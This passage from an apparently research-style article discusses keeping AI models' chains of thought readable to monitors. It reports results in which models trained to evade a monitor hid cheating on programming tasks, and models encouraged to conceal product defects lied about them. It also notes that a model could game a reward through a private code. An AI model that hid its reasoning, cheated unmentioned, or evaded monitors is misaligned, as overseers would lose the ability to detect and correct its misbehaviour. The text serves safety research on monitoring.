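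The risk also depends on whether the unreadable text helps the model work. If it does, a penalty might shift that work into the network's internal activations and leave fluent sentences that no longer reflect it. If the drift hypothesis is right, the text does almost nothing, and the model can drop it without losing anything a monitor would need. Form penalties are therefore safest when drift caused the problem. The published language-reward studies measured consistency and task performance, but they don't report whether the models became less likely to mention cheating.

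### Rewarding reasoning that predicts the output

Another approach is to reward reasoning for being informative, without requiring a monitor to approve it. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) uses the mutual information between a model's reasoning and its output, which measures how much the reasoning reveals about the output beyond what the prompt reveals.

They sample a group of rollouts for one prompt and calculate how probable each output would be after each chain of thought in the group. The reward for a rollout is

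(1/length of output) × [ln(probability of the output after its own reasoning) − ln(average probability of the output after all the group's reasoning)].

For example, suppose a one-token output has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.1 after each of three other chains of thought. The average of the four is 0.275, so the reward is ln(0.8/0.275), or about 1.07. If the probability were 0.8 after all four, the reward would be zero, because the output would be no more likely after its own reasoning than after the others.

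A model could earn this reward by inventing a private code in which odd phrases stand for particular outputs. To discourage that, Anwar and colleagues limit how far training can change the outputs that follow a given chain of thought. They also cap the reward of the most informative rollouts in each group, so that training concentrates on the rest.

They tested the method on three models whose reasoning other kinds of training had made less useful to monitors.

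| What had degraded the reasoning | Measure | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training to write shorter reasoning | Lost monitorability recovered, on science questions | 0% | 56% |
| Training to evade a monitor on programming tasks | Cheats that a monitor caught | 1.4% | 37.4% |
| Same | Programs that really worked | 11.2% | 48.6% |
| Documents that encouraged hiding product defects | Lies about defects that a monitor caught | 39.5% | 93.1% |
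| Same | Lies, among responses about defective products | 55.6% | 24.5% |

The first result preserved 80% of the token savings from shorter reasoning, but recovery was weaker on competition mathematics, at 24%. The initial loss was also small, from 3.79 to 3.48 on a scale that ends at 4. The programming result is more striking. False alarms rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. Anwar and colleagues also trained a comparison model that they rewarded simply for writing more, and only 3.9% of its cheats were caught, even though its reasoning was about as long.

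The method has drawbacks. On the programming tasks, the average chain of thought grew from 53 to 237 tokens, though it shrank on three safety benchmarks. The number of probability calculations grows with the square of the group size, from 64 per prompt with groups of eight to 4,096 with groups of 64. Anwar and colleagues haven't yet established how well the gains persist through further training.

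The method has a larger gap for unreadable reasoning because it targets missing information, and Anwar and colleagues treat legibility as a separate problem. Forty repetitions of "illusions" don't lower the reward if they leave the output's probability unchanged. A strange phrase that already predicts the output could even raise the reward. The method therefore adds little or no selection against harmless nonsense, and a developer worried about drift would need to combine it with one of the other settings.

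### An experiment to compare the settings

Most of these predictions come from a toy model, but one experiment could test several of them together. Researchers would take a small open model and a set of problems that it solves about half the time. Before reinforcement learning, they would fine-tune the model to use ten odd phrases and ten plain ones, each in about 10% of its rollouts. The phrases should be unrelated to the problems. Planting them gives every run a known starting frequency and avoids choosing only words that later became common.

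A training team would first need to measure η by rewarding one extra phrase directly and timing its spread. If η were near the 0.00015 estimated from accuracy, drift would be far too slow to matter in a run of ordinary length, and there would be little reason to continue.

Otherwise, the main experiment would train the model under every combination of four factors:

| Factor | First setting | Second setting |
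| --- | --- | --- |
| Rollouts per update | 128 | 512 |
| Learning rate | Standard, for 2,000 updates | Half, for 4,000 updates |
| Readability penalty | None | 0.05 for each odd phrase that a judge finds |
| KL penalty | None | Weak, towards the fixed starting model |

Every run would use groups of eight and leave out the division by the standard deviation, so that the penalty has the same size in every group. The four combinations with neither penalty show drift most clearly and should get ten seeds each. Ten seeds give about an 80% chance of detecting a halved spread between seeds, if the researchers measure the frequencies precisely. The other twelve combinations would need only five seeds each. In total, the 100 runs would use about 96 million rollouts, which is 18 times as many rollouts as R1-Zero's run used, though with a much smaller model.

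The toy model predicts the following changes in the odd phrases. The figure for the readability penalty assumes that η is 0.1 and that the judge finds every phrase.

| Change in setting | If the phrases have no effect on success | If they slightly lower it | If they raise it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four times the rollouts | Same average, half the spread between seeds | Decline more reliably | Spread more reliably |
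| Half the learning rate, twice the updates | Same average, about 30% less spread | Decline more reliably | Spread more reliably |
| Readability penalty | Fall from 10% to about 5% | Fall slightly further | Fall only if the penalty exceeds the benefit |
| KL penalty | Stay near 10% | Level off below 10% | Level off above 10% |

The plain phrases serve as a control. If their frequency varies as much as that of the odd phrases, chance is moving both. If only the odd phrases become more common, and in most seeds, some training pressure favours them, and Apollo Research's framework might help to identify it. Planted phrases can't be used to measure how often a model invents new nonsense, so the researchers should also score the rest of the reasoning at regular checkpoints, using human readers and a judge not used in training. To measure each setting's drawbacks, they would record accuracy on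 new problems, response length and computing time.

Researchers should include a loophole they know about in some of the problems, so that they can measure the share of exploits the model doesn't mention. About 40 exploits with the readability penalty and 40 without would usually be enough to detect a change in this share as large as the one in Google's run. Detecting a rise from 11% to 15% would take about 1,100 exploits with the penalty and 1,100 without, and more if the share varies between seeds. If the share rose with the penalty, the objection to grading the content of reasoning would also apply to grading its form, and a KL penalty would be the better choice even if it slowed learning.
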